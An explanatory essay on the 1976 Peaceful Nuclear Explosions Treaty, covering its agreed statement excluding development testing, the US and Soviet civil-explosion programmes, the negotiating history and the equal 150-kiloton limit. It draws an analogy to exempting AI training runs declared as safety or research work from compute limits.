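# The "peaceful application" rule of the 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty and its use for AI training declared as safety or research work

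## What was the PNE Treaty, and why did it need to define a peaceful explosion?

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, or PNE Treaty, is a 1976 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on underground nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as digging canals or freeing natural gas. It allows each country to set them off outside its weapon test sites. In return, each must limit any single explosion to 150 kilotons (one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), hand over data on every explosion, and admit the other side's observers to the largest ones. A short agreed statement accompanying the treaty sets out what does not count as a "peaceful application". Its most important exclusion is "development testing of nuclear explosives", which roughly means setting off a nuclear explosive in order to develop the explosive itself, even if the explosive is for digging canals.

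The drafters needed to define a peaceful explosion because the country that sets off an explosion also declares its purpose, and seismographs abroad record only the shock. Governments that wanted to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but exempt safety and research work, would also have to deal with declarations of purpose from those doing the training.

### Two programmes of civil explosions

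A peaceful nuclear explosion, or PNE, is a nuclear explosion with a civil purpose. In November 1949, about ten weeks after the first Soviet bomb test, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vishinsky told the United Nations that his country was using atomic energy for its domestic economy, to blow up mountains and irrigate deserts. But the first Soviet explosion with a civil purpose did not take place until January 1965. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998), a detailed history of the US and Soviet programmes, recounts the speech. Nordyke wrote as an insider, having directed an arms control centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

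The United States started first, when its Atomic Energy Commission founded Project Plowshare in 1957. Plowshare carried out twelve field experiments between 1961 and 1973. Six dug craters, mostly as research for a sea-level canal to replace the Panama Canal. The largest of these, Sedan, released 104 kilotons in 1962. The other six were contained underground, and three of them were attempts to fracture tight rock and release the gas in it. The gas flowed, but it contained traces of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the public would not accept even slightly radioactive gas. Producing gas this way would also have required explosions at hundreds of wells. The United States ended the programme in 1977.

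Plowshare also paid for 16 explosions to develop devices. Nine were meant to help develop an explosive that relied very little on fission, so that excavation would scatter less radioactivity. Five were meant to produce new superheavy elements, one to test an emplacement technique, and one to develop a narrow, low-tritium explosive for gas wells. By Nordyke's count, 16 of 28 US explosions (the more common total is 27) were for developing devices rather than for a canal or a gas field. The 1976 wording refers to "nuclear explosives", not weapons, so it covers developing a cleaner explosive for canals, even without a military motive, just as it covers developing a warhead. All 16 took place at the Nevada weapon test site, where the agreed statement would later have required such work to happen.

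The Soviet programme started later and grew much larger. Nordyke counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, using 128 explosives. A Russian tally lists 124 explosions and 135 explosives. Nordyke's total leaves out the tests of special civil devices at weapon test sites, so neither programme's overall total is an exact count of civil projects.

The most common use, in 39 of the 122 explosions, was deep seismic sounding, in which geologists map the Earth's crust from the shock of a buried explosion. Another 25 created underground cavities to store gas condensate, a light liquid that comes up with natural gas. Engineers set off 21 to raise the output of oil and gas fields, 13 to produce heavy elements, 10 to move earth, and 5 to shut off gas wells that were burning out of control. Most of the explosions were small, and 111 of the 128 explosives had a yield (the energy released) of 20 kilotons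 or less.

Some of these projects worked. The explosions closed four runaway wells after every other method available in the Soviet Union had failed. Other results were poor. Almost half the cavities in salt at the two main sites failed, and Russia now has more than a hundred places with buried high-level radioactivity that need indefinite monitoring. But these were real civil projects, sponsored by the ministries of gas, oil and geology. Most were not disguised weapon tests, and the Soviet Union would not have signed a treaty that treated them all as such.

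### The gap in the 1974 treaty

The treaty needed a definition because the device alone could not show whether an explosion was peaceful. The White House, presenting the two test treaties in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), acknowledged "no essential distinction" between the technology of an explosive used as a weapon and one used for civil work. The two were also close organisationally in the Soviet Union, where a chief weapons designer, Alexander Zakharenkov, headed the civil programme and the country's two weapons laboratories supplied the explosives, at first by adapting military ones.

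Some civil explosives had distinctive features, because designers wanted less fission, less tritium, and a casing slim enough for a borehole. An outsider could have confirmed these features by examining the device, but no nuclear power would have allowed that, and a distant seismograph could not detect them.

Other countries could mistake a peaceful explosion for a weapon test, as the United States did with the first Soviet PNE. In January 1965 the Soviet Union set off a 140-kiloton explosion under the dry bed of the Chagan river in Kazakhstan to make a reservoir. About a fifth of the radioactive products escaped, and American and Japanese instruments detected some of them over Japan. According to Nordyke, the United States thought the explosion was a large weapon test that had leaked by accident, and asked for an explanation. Moscow replied that the explosion had been deep underground and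 the leak insignificant. The civil purpose was genuine, since the lake is still there and cattle drink from it.

Earlier, the Soviet Union had been the suspicious side. At a 1958 UN conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the chief Soviet delegate, Vasiliy Emelyanov, attacked Plowshare as a cover for evading a halt to bomb tests. By the early 1970s, Plowshare was fading, the Soviet programme was expanding, and the two governments had largely exchanged positions. This reversal is some evidence that the worry was about the structure of an exemption and not only about Soviet conduct, because the side with less use for civil explosions distrusted them more in both periods.

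This became a treaty problem on 3 July 1974, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Article III exempts explosions "for peaceful purposes" and calls for a separate agreement on them. Under the treaty's protocol, any nuclear explosion at a declared test site counts as a weapon test, so the exemption applies only elsewhere.

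On its own, the exemption would have undermined much of the limit. A country could have set off a 500-kiloton warhead beneath a remote gas field and called it gas stimulation. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a chapter of a US study of arms control from the mid-1980s, describes a subtler concern, that a country could use a device intended for a weapon in a legitimate civil project. Because the canal or cavern would be real and the declaration true but incomplete, checking for false declarations would not stop weapon designers from getting their measurements.

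According to the National Academies, the negotiators saw the difficulty but ran out of time. Both leaders wanted a treaty to sign at the Moscow summit, and the delegations negotiated the weapon-test treaty in about three weeks. They left civil explosions to a companion treaty, which took eighteen months to negotiate.

The PNE Treaty needed the agreed statement because its definitions do not explain "peaceful". Article II defines "explosion" as any individual or group underground nuclear explosion "for peaceful purposes", and "explosive" as any device for producing an individual explosion. The second definition does not distinguish civil devices from military ones, so the distinction depends entirely on the word "peaceful" in the first.

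### India's test of May 1974

On 18 May 1974, while Washington and Moscow were preparing for the summit, India made the question public by exploding a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. The Indian government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, said it was studying uses in mining and earth-moving, and said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. It announced a yield of about 12 kilotons, but several outside estimates were lower.

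The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s on a promise of peaceful use. In India's view, an explosion for peaceful purposes kept that promise. Canada disagreed and suspended nuclear assistance within days. Their agreement had not settled whether an explosive could count as peaceful.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already barred members without nuclear weapons from acquiring nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. A member that wants a harbour blasted out may ask a nuclear power to do it, but it may not build the explosive. India had refused to join the treaty, so the rule did not bind it. Nor did the PNE Treaty, which has only two parties.

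In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, told the Press Trust of India that the device had been a bomb and that the test had not been all that peaceful. His remark is strong evidence about what the device was, since few people were better placed to know, but weaker evidence about what Indira Gandhi's government intended in 1974, because he made it 23 years later, a few months before India tested openly as a nuclear weapon state in 1998. India conducted no tests in between and took years to build usable weapons.

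It is plausible that India's government had not decided whether to build nuclear weapons, and that "peaceful" suited it because the word committed it to so little. The explosion demonstrated a working design, and India kept that knowledge whatever it later chose to do with it. Even an honest inquiry into motives in 1974 might have found nothing to object to, whereas a rule against developing the explosive would have applied on the day of the test.

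### Dates, present status and record of use

Talks on the PNE Treaty opened in Moscow on 7 October 1974 and finished in April 1976. Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 28 May 1976, each in his own capital. Ratification then stalled for reasons mostly unrelated to peaceful explosions. Ford did not want a Senate debate during an election campaign, Jimmy Carter did not want to endanger more important treaties, and Ronald Reagan's administration wanted stronger verification first. Meanwhile, both countries said they would respect the limits. Between 1976 and early 1985, the United States privately sent 13 inquiries about explosions that might have exceeded 150 kilotons, and the Soviet Union sent eight. The two countries agreed a stricter protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

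By then neither country was carrying out PNEs. The last Soviet one had taken place on 6 September 1988, and the American programme was over. The Soviet canal project that would have needed very large group explosions had lost its backing. NTI's *PNE Treaty*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, records no PNE by either country since the treaty took effect. Observers did not attend any during the fourteen years of informal compliance. Nordyke states that neither side ever carried out a PNE large enough to trigger the on-site provisions.

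So the detailed observer rules were never used. Negotiators showed that two hostile powers could agree on such rules, which was new at the time, but nobody found out whether the rules would have caught a weapon test inside a civil project. Observers would probably have missed most of the programme anyway, because even the 1990 protocol allows on-site inspection only above 35 kilotons, and the great majority of Soviet PNEs were well below that.

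The treaty appears to still be in force. It renews automatically every five years unless a party gives notice of termination, and the latest renewal was due in December 2025. Neither party may withdraw while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty remains in force. In its annual report on arms control compliance, the U.S. State Department (2025) treated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as binding and raised concerns that Russia had conducted weapon tests without the notification it requires. Neither government is known to have terminated either treaty since.

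The wider limits on nuclear testing are less settled. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would prohibit both civil and military nuclear explosions, had still not taken effect in September 2026, when the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* marked its thirtieth anniversary. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia had both threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear testing.

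### Did the Soviet programme help weapon designers?

The public evidence is thin and mostly circumstantial. Weapons laboratories ran the programme and gained experience from it, and Russia has released few details of the devices they developed. One of the 122 explosions tested decoupling, which means exploding a device inside a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal. The technique is of interest to people who want to hide a test or detect a hidden one, but it has no obvious place in a programme for the national economy.

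The most suggestive case involves three explosions in 1969 and 1970 on the Mangyshlak Plateau, east of the Caspian Sea. Their declared aim was to study craters that might serve as reservoirs, but Soviet planners never used the craters for water. Russian newspapers reported in the early 1990s that the real aim had been to scout a new site for megaton-scale weapon tests. Nordyke calls the reports unconfirmed but finds them consistent with the history, because the Soviet military needed such a site at the time and opened one in the Arctic in 1972. If the reports are right, the military benefit was information about the site rather than the device, and a rule about developing explosives would not have covered it.

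Other evidence suggests that the overall benefit was modest. Until its 1989 moratorium, the Soviet Union could legally test weapons at its test sites with full instruments. These tests had no yield limit before 1976 and a limit of 150 kilotons afterward. A small explosion in a Siberian borehole therefore gave weapon designers little that they couldn't get at a test site. The Soviet Union also carried out no PNEs during its 18-month suspension of weapon tests in 1985 and 1986, when they would have been most useful as cover.

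That changes under a complete ban. Nordyke argues that once all other testing has stopped, any civil explosion can give its designers information that other countries can't get. *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a paper from the Livermore laboratory, attributes the same reasoning to the United States, which held that any peaceful use could further weapons research, so a comprehensive ban would have to cover all of them. A loophole is therefore worth more when the rule around it is stricter. The modest Soviet record comes from a period when the main rule was loose, so it offers little reassurance about an exemption from a strict rule.

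### The same question about AI training

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots and coding agents consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that calculates with them. The weights determine how the model responds to an input. A training run is a computation that changes the weights. It gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times.

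Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in such a run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For language models a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute gives a regulator a single figure for the size of a run, much as yield does for an explosion.

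Developers train AI models in stages. In pretraining, a new model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text and acquires most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples or tasks. It can teach the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and it can also make the model a better programmer.

In an evaluation, the evaluator gives the model test problems and scores the answers without changing the weights, so on these definitions an evaluation is not a training run. In practice the boundary is less clear, because a model may fail a test that it could pass after a little more training. Evaluators who want to know the worst a model could do sometimes give it that training. This elicitation training is meant to measure risk, but it also makes the model better at the dangerous task.

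Suppose governments agreed to limit AI training, by compute or some other measure, and a developer declared a run beyond the limit to be safety or research work. Even if the developer were sincere, the run would use the same chips and much the same code as a commercial one. In one respect this case is harder than the nuclear one, because an explosive destroys itself and leaves its designers with data, while a training run produces a working model that anyone with the weights can copy and use. Governments could exempt the run based on the declaration, count it like any other, or follow the drafters of 1976 and refuse the exemption to any run that develops the model's capabilities, whatever the developer wants them for.

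## What does the agreed statement forbid, and what does it leave undefined?

The ban is one line in Article III of the PNE Treaty. Each party undertakes not to carry out "any explosion which does not carry out a peaceful application". The line stands beside the 150-kiloton limit but applies at every size, so even a one-kiloton explosion needs a peaceful application. It also covers taking part in such an explosion in another country. The treaty contains no definition of "peaceful application", and most of the meaning comes from the agreed statement, which lists two things that do not count as one:

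- Under clause (a), "development testing of nuclear explosives" is not a peaceful application. A party may do it only inside the weapon test sites it has specified under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.
- Under clause (b), it is not a peaceful application to associate a PNE with "test facilities, instrumentation or procedures" that are "related only to testing of nuclear weapons or their effects". A weapon's effects are what its shock and radiation do to targets such as bunkers and missiles.

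The statement is a separate document from the treaty. According to the State Department's *The Department of State Bulletin* (1976), the heads of the two delegations initialled it in Moscow on 13 May 1976, fifteen days before Ford and Brezhnev signed the treaty. The delegation heads were Walter Stoessel, the US ambassador, and Igor Morokhov, a deputy minister in the ministry that ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. The treaty includes its protocol as an integral part but does not mention the statement. This probably matters little in practice, because under the usual rules of interpretation, a text that all parties agree on while concluding a treaty counts as part of its context.

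### A rule about place

Clause (a) still allows development testing, but only at weapon test sites. A laboratory that wants a cleaner explosive for canals, for example, has to fire its prototypes at such a site. Each firing counts as a weapon test, like any other explosion there, so it falls under both the 150-kiloton limit and a looser duty in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to keep the number of weapon tests to a minimum. The US government's introduction to the text, in *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, confirms this reading, describing the rule as covering "any nuclear explosive" and concluding that such testing counts as the testing of a weapon.

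American officials sometimes defined peaceful explosions by where they took place. In July 1977, at Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings published as *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977), Senator Frank Church asked what a peaceful test was and how anyone could distinguish it from another kind. Paul Warnke, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that an explosion at a weapon test site was a weapon test and an explosion anywhere else was a peaceful one. The two treaties do divide explosions this way, but Article III also requires an explosion outside the test sites to carry out a peaceful application, and developing the explosive does not count as one.

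The word "application" seems to matter here. Article II already defines an "explosion" as one "for peaceful purposes", so if purpose and application meant the same thing, the ban in Article III would prohibit nothing. A sensible reading is that the purpose is what a country hopes to achieve, while an application is a job the explosion itself does, such as breaking rock around a gas well. Firing a prototype canal explosive in an empty desert has a peaceful purpose, since someone wants a canal, but the explosion doesn't dig one. This reading is an inference from the wording, and the documents printed with the Senate hearings include no article-by-article analysis that might confirm it.

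### Four gaps in the wording

The agreed statement gives two exclusions but does not list what is allowed. The protocol requires each country to tell the other the purpose of every planned explosion and to describe project features relevant to "confirmation of purpose", but it does not specify which purposes qualify. The negotiators could have written a list. The American delegation had instructions to seek an exchange of detailed descriptions of the two programmes. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Roland Timerbaev, who represented the Soviet Foreign Ministry in the talks, lists the uses that the Soviet Union had in mind. They included storing harmful industrial waste underground, mining ore and building dams, as well as the more familiar gas and canal projects. His list ends with "etc.", and a country with an expanding programme had good reason to want an equally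 open-ended treaty.

The statement therefore does not exclude research as such. It singles out research on the explosive. Deep seismic sounding produces only measurements, yet Warnke included it when he described the Soviet civil uses to the senators. The statement is less clear about experiments on a technique, such as an explosion that makes a crater so that engineers can study craters. If nobody ever uses the crater, one could argue that the explosion did not carry out an application, and the text does not resolve this.

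The second gap is that neither the treaty nor the statement defines "development". Specialists often use the word for one kind of test among several. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats development tests separately from tests of a weapon's reliability, safety and effects. In that narrow sense, clause (a) would not cover firing an old design to check that it still works. In a broad sense, "development" would include any explosion from which designers learn something. That would leave no lawful PNEs, because designers learn something from every explosion, if only whether the yield matched the prediction.

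The workable meaning has to lie between these readings, and it again depends on purpose. Under clause (a), it doesn't matter whether the designers are working for the army or the gas ministry, but it still matters whether they set off the explosion to learn about the explosive or to use it. That is still a question about reasons, but it is easier to answer because some of the evidence is on record, such as whether the design has been fired before.

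A third gap comes from the word "only" in clause (b). An instrument with any civil use is not "related only to" weapons, so the clause does not cover it, however useful its readings may be to a weapons laboratory. The drafters could hardly have left the word out, because a ban on every instrument of interest to weapon testers would have included the treaty's own means of verification. For group explosions above 150 kilotons, the protocol gives foreign observers the right to measure each yield with an electrical cable that the shock wave crushes as it spreads. American laboratories used the same technique, called SLIFER.

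Before the signing, the State Department sent its NATO allies a briefing paper, which appears in *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. The paper states that associating test facilities, instrumentation or procedures with a PNE would not be a peaceful application, but it omits the words "related only to" and everything after them. The actual clause is much narrower than this summary, which, taken literally, would have ruled out putting any test instruments near a civil explosion.

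The fourth gap arises because clause (a) refers to "nuclear explosives" and clause (b) to "nuclear weapons". The difference looks deliberate, and it supports the view that clause (a) was meant to cover civil devices. But it also leaves an instrument whose only use is in developing a civil explosive outside clause (b). Its presence at a canal site would be a reason to suspect development testing, but would not in itself be a breach.

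### How the rule got into the treaty

The concerns behind both clauses were there when the talks opened. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 273* (1974), dated 7 October 1974, Henry Kissinger instructed the American delegation to set out three criteria for any agreement:

- PNEs must not give either side weapon-related benefits that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty would otherwise preclude or limit.
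- Each side must be able to verify adequately that they are not doing so.
- The agreement must be consistent with existing treaties, especially the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders.

The delegation was also to ask what provisions the Soviet side would propose against such benefits, "particularly weapon development, military effects experiments, or testing of stockpile weapons". Clause (a) of the agreed statement covers weapon development, broadened to include every nuclear explosive, and clause (b) covers effects experiments. The statement has no separate clause for testing stockpile weapons, which means firing a warhead already in service to check that it works.

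The Soviet side "explicitly accepted" the three criteria in the second round of talks, between 10 February and 22 March 1975, according to the State Department's *Telegram 77350* to its NATO mission. The telegram is an American account written for allies, but Timerbaev's memoir supports its substance. He accepts that a country could have tested improvements to its weapons and passed the tests off as PNEs, and he thinks this justified limits on the Soviet programme.

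Clause (a) of the agreed statement was stricter than the principle the negotiators had started from, so accepting the American criteria did not amount to accepting the clause. Because Soviet designers could lawfully test at their own weapon sites, a 20-kiloton development test elsewhere would arguably have met the first criterion, but it would still have broken clause (a).

During the same round, Morokhov made a proposal that sounds like an early version of the rule. The Americans wanted separate limits for "contained" explosions, which stay underground, and "excavation" explosions, which throw up earth. The State Department's *Telegram 2091 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department* (1975) records that on 14 February Morokhov said he would rather divide PNEs into those "under development" and those "mastered".

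The evidence that clause (a) originated in Morokhov's proposal is weak. Morokhov was sorting explosions and may well have meant their uses, whereas clause (a) concerns the device. Closing a runaway gas well, for example, was a fairly mature technique by then, while digging a canal was not. His two categories would also both have been types of PNE, presumably under different conditions, but the agreed statement excludes development testing from PNEs. The telegram defines neither of his terms and describes his remarks as brief and preliminary. The proposal seems to have lapsed by the end of the round, since it is missing from the State Department's list of Soviet positions, which sorts explosions by yield and by whether they are contained.

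For a time, the Americans also wanted a physical test for some civil devices. They proposed limiting the fission yield of each excavation explosive to 0.2 kilotons, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 297* (1975). Fission would then have supplied less than 0.2 percent of the energy of a 150-kiloton explosive. Inspectors would have checked the limit by drilling for samples of melted rock. The Soviet side indicated that it might accept a fission limit but did not indicate how anyone would verify it. The Americans then proposed a single 150-kiloton limit for all individual PNEs, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 304* (1975) told the delegation that this limit would make a fission restriction unnecessary. After that, no physical property of a device helped determine whether its use was peaceful.

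The rule on development testing probably entered the text between September 1975 and early March 1976. In September, Kissinger's advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt summarised the American draft treaty for him in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Their list of its key elements doesn't mention development tests or weapon-effects instruments, although the summary may have left such a rule out. By early March, Scowcroft (1976) was describing the rule as already agreed, telling Kissinger in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* that "PNE device development must be done at the weapons test site". None of these documents shows which side proposed the rule.

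Scowcroft's memorandum gives one practical reason for wanting the rule. American officials worried that the Soviet Union could cheat by announcing a group explosion of 20 to 30 devices of about 20 kilotons each, then firing devices that yielded less than 5 to 10 kilotons. The shortfall could hide one undeclared explosion of perhaps 300 kilotons. Scowcroft thought this implausible, partly because Moscow would have to explain how so many "proven PNE devices" had failed at once. If only proven devices may leave the test site, their yields should be predictable, so Moscow could not easily explain the failures as it could with untested designs.

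### Three explosions under the rule

Suppose engineers lower a 15-kiloton explosive into a borehole under a gas field to fracture the rock. The same design has worked in several earlier explosions, and the instruments on site measure gas pressure and ground motion. The explosion is clearly lawful because the engineers are using the explosive rather than developing it, they have attached nothing that is used only for weapon testing, and the explosion serves a civil purpose. It is lawful even though the laboratory will learn something from the yield.

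The case is less clear if the explosive is a warhead taken from the stockpile. The treaty does not require a special civil design. If the warhead is still under development, clause (a) requires it to be exploded at the test site. If it has been in service for years and the army wants to know whether it still works, neither clause applies on the narrow meaning of "development", and the explosion does yield gas. The strongest argument against the explosion is in the preamble, where the parties express a desire that PNEs "shall not be used for purposes related to nuclear weapons". A preamble can guide the reading of a doubtful clause, but it does not create a prohibition. So the text probably permits such a test, which was the third item listed in the American instructions of 1974.

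Senator John Glenn asked a similar question at the 1977 hearings: whether, even with inspection, the Soviet Union could test a device for a submarine missile and call it a PNE. Warnke said it unquestionably could, but would have no reason to, because the size limit was the same either way. He did not mention the agreed statement. His answer is reasonable with respect to incentives, and it suggests that he relied on the equal limits to protect the United States far more than on the definition of a peaceful application.

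Suppose a laboratory designs an excavation explosive that relies very little on fission and fires it for the first time on the route of a canal, where it digs a stretch that the planners need. There was a serious reason to want such a device, because American studies in 1975 indicated that major excavation projects did not appear possible without breaking the Limited Test Ban Treaty's rule on debris. The setting was also realistic. Scowcroft reported that the Soviet Union had four explosives with a combined yield under 100 kilotons in readiness along the planned Kama–Pechora canal.

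Clause (a) probably forbids this explosion. A first firing is the usual way to find out whether a design works, and the statement makes no exception for a test that is also useful. The clause covers all nuclear explosives, so it does not matter that the device has no military role. Scowcroft's contrast between device development and "proven" devices supports this reading. The laboratory's best reply would be that it had finished the design on paper, so the explosion was an application and not a test, but that is hard to believe when the design is wholly new.

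The reply gets stronger with each later firing. After one success at the test site, the laboratory might take the device to the canal and find that it needs a slimmer casing for wet rock or a slightly higher yield for the crater. The treaty sets no threshold, such as a number of prior firings or a list of permitted changes, for when an adjusted device becomes a new explosive. The laboratory could therefore do a good deal of development in steps that each look like routine engineering. Clause (b) would not stop it either, provided that the instruments measured the performance of a civil explosive.

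In the last case, the gas engineers use their proven explosive again, but a military team adds its own equipment. If the team puts missile components underground to see how they withstand the radiation, clause (b) clearly forbids it, even though the gas project is genuine, because nobody needs missile components to produce gas. This makes the clause useful when an explosion has two purposes, since it can be applied without deciding which was the main one.

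Most equipment is harder to classify than a missile part. Gauges that record how a strong ground shock travels through rock would help predict whether a storage cavern or a buried command post will hold. They are not "related only to" weapons, so the statement permits them, even if the military team paid for them and keeps the data. A country that wanted data on weapons effects could collect a good deal of it by choosing instruments for which it could name a civil use.

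Even the clear version leaves the consequence of a breach undefined. Clause (b) excludes "associating" the equipment with an explosion carried out "in accordance with the Treaty". This could mean that the whole explosion becomes unlawful under Article III, or only that the team must take its equipment away. Clause (a) at least specifies where the excluded activity may happen. The treaty sets up a Joint Consultative Commission for disputes of this kind, where the two governments can discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission can consider amendments, but it has no power to rule against either side. It has never had such a case to consider, because neither country has carried out a PNE while the treaty has been in force.

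## Why did peaceful explosions get the same size limit as weapon tests?

The equal limit was the treaty's main safeguard against weapon tests disguised as civil projects. The negotiators had found no way to show that a peaceful explosion had no military value, so they capped every individual explosion at 150 kilotons, whatever its purpose. A country that mislabeled a weapon test would therefore gain no extra yield. Fred Iklé, then director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told reporters on the morning of the signing that there was "no incentive" to test weapons under a peaceful label, because each country could run the same tests at its weapon sites (White House, *Press Conference of Fred Ikle*, 1976).

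### What officials told the Senate

At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1977 hearings, senators repeatedly asked how anyone would recognise a weapon test labelled as a peaceful explosion. The officials mostly conceded that nobody could, but argued that this did not matter.

Warnke told Senator Church that location separated a peaceful explosion from a weapon test, but that the difference was important only for group explosions, since the size limit was otherwise the same. Church then asked how one could tell whether a test had military advantages. Warnke said this was very difficult, and that the negotiators had chosen a single limit for that reason. His reply to Senator Glenn about the missile warhead also relied on the limits being equal, but he added that such a test would be a problem under a complete test ban with an exception for PNEs.

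Senator Clifford Case asked Alfred Starbird whether the United States would know if the Soviet Union put a weapon in a hole and called the explosion peaceful. Starbird ran national security programmes at the Energy Research and Development Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. He first replied that the Soviet Union would get no benefit that it could not get at a test site. When Case asked again, Starbird said that one could see signs of a peaceful application, but "we have found no way of telling" that the explosion would not also bring significant military benefit.

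An observer can therefore confirm only part of a declaration. A borehole under a gas field is good evidence that someone wants gas, but it doesn't show what the designers will learn from the explosive. These officials wanted the Senate to approve the treaties, which gave them a reason to make the treaties sound easy to police, so their admission that they could not check a "peaceful" label is quite credible.

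Church also worried that permitting PNEs would set a precedent for countries that wanted a bomb, as India had shown in 1974. Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, saw the equal limit as a partial reply. He said the two powers had made clear by adopting it that peaceful explosions bring weapons benefits.

### The Soviet request for larger explosions

*Memorandum From John Marcum of the National Security Council Staff* traces the need for a separate treaty to the Moscow summit of July 1974, where Soviet negotiators insisted on the right to exceed 150 kilotons in peaceful explosions. When the talks opened that October, they asked for no limit on the size or number of peaceful explosions, according to the U.S. Mission to NATO's *Telegram 178 From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1975). For explosions above 150 kilotons, they offered to announce the time, place,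 yield and purpose in advance, and the actual yield and results afterward.

They justified this by Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises the benefits of peaceful explosions to members without nuclear weapons. The Soviet list of planned uses included no contained explosion above 100 kilotons, so the Americans offered that as a limit for contained PNEs. The Soviet delegation declined, partly because some uses might eventually need much larger yields.

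The Soviet position then softened in stages. By March 1975, the delegation was proposing limits of 150 kilotons for a single contained explosion and 500 for a single excavation explosion, with a small number of explosions allowed above that. By the end of October, it was asking for only three explosions a year above 150 kilotons. The two countries would negotiate special checks for each one in a joint commission, which Marcum thought would effectively give the United States a veto.

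There was an engineering case for large explosions, because moving earth takes a great deal of energy. A memorandum by Nordyke, printed with the Senate hearings, gives figures for three possible routes for an American sea-level canal. The largest single explosives would have yielded 1.5 to 3 megatons, 10 to 20 times the limit that the treaty eventually set. The United States lost little by accepting a limit that ruled out this canal, because it had already given up the idea.

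The Soviet Union apparently also lost little by accepting the limit. Morokhov, the chief Soviet negotiator, badly weakened his delegation's case when, according to Marcum, he privately told an American official in London that engineers could build the whole Kama–Pechora canal within the 150-kiloton limit and that his country would need no exceptions for at least three years.

In April 1976, *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State* told allies that the two sides had tried hard to find a way to allow larger individual explosions without providing weapons benefits, but had not found one. The treaty defers the question to an unspecified date and prohibits such explosions unless it is amended to permit them.

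### What a false label gains under three rules

A country that falsely declares a weapon test peaceful gains whatever the rules allow for peaceful explosions but not for weapon tests. Suppose a laboratory wants to test two warheads, one of 20 kilotons and one of 400, and everyone believes its declarations. The table shows what it gains by declaring the tests peaceful. The second rule uses the Soviet proposal of 500 kilotons for excavation, and the third combines a complete ban on weapon tests with an exemption for PNEs up to 150 kilotons.

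| Rule | 20-kiloton warhead | 400-kiloton warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons for both kinds | Nothing, because the test is lawful at a weapon site | Nothing, because the test is unlawful under either label |
| 150 for weapons, 500 for excavation | Nothing, because the test is lawful at a weapon site | A test that would otherwise be unlawful |
| Zero for weapons, 150 for peaceful explosions | A test that would otherwise be unlawful | Nothing, because the test is unlawful under either label |

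Labeling a test as peaceful helps only with large weapons under the second rule, but under the third it helps with every weapon up to 150 kilotons. Most tests were far smaller than that. In February 1977, a working group of the US National Security Council's Special Coordination Committee counted more than 480 American underground weapon tests since 1963, about 300 of them below 10 kilotons. An exemption for PNEs could therefore have allowed most of the testing that a complete ban was supposed to stop.

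Governments can keep the two limits equal at any level, including zero. Robert Fri, the acting head of Starbird's agency, told the senators that the link should apply "all the way down", so a ban on weapon tests would have to end PNEs too. But honest users lose more as the limit falls. The 150-kiloton limit made the Soviet Union give up a few large explosions that it might never have needed, while a limit of zero would also have ended the explosions it used for gas wells and seismic soundings.

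A compute limit on AI training would present the same choice. If the limit also applied to safety runs, a developer would gain nothing by labeling a run as safety work, but genuine safety work that needed a larger run could not go ahead.

The equal limit was also easy to accept because it restricted weapon designers so little. Church, who supported the treaties, complained that 150 kilotons was so far above either country's military needs that it hardly restrained their programmes. Glenn pointed out that the United States was developing ever smaller weapons, including artillery shells of a few kilotons, and Warnke agreed that a lot of weapons development would be unaffected.

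### Why equal limits were not enough

Even if a false label gained nothing, the agreed statement's rule on development testing closed what Robert Buchheim, who had helped negotiate the treaty, called a loophole in the test ban treaty. A reporter at the 1976 briefing asked why something so central had ended up in a separate document. Buchheim said that the delegations had struggled to define "peaceful application" and found it easier to agree on what it was not. Without the statement, he said, a country could argue that developing an explosive for later civil use was itself a peaceful application. It could then go outside the test sites and set off explosions whose only visible feature was the development of a device.

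Iklé added that the treaty permitted applications, not tests, but he allowed experiments that tested an engineering effect. He said the American gas explosions in Colorado had been tests of this kind, and that only development of the device itself belonged at a weapon site. His remark suggests that the American side would have accepted an explosion made to study a crater. The agreed statement leaves that case unclear.

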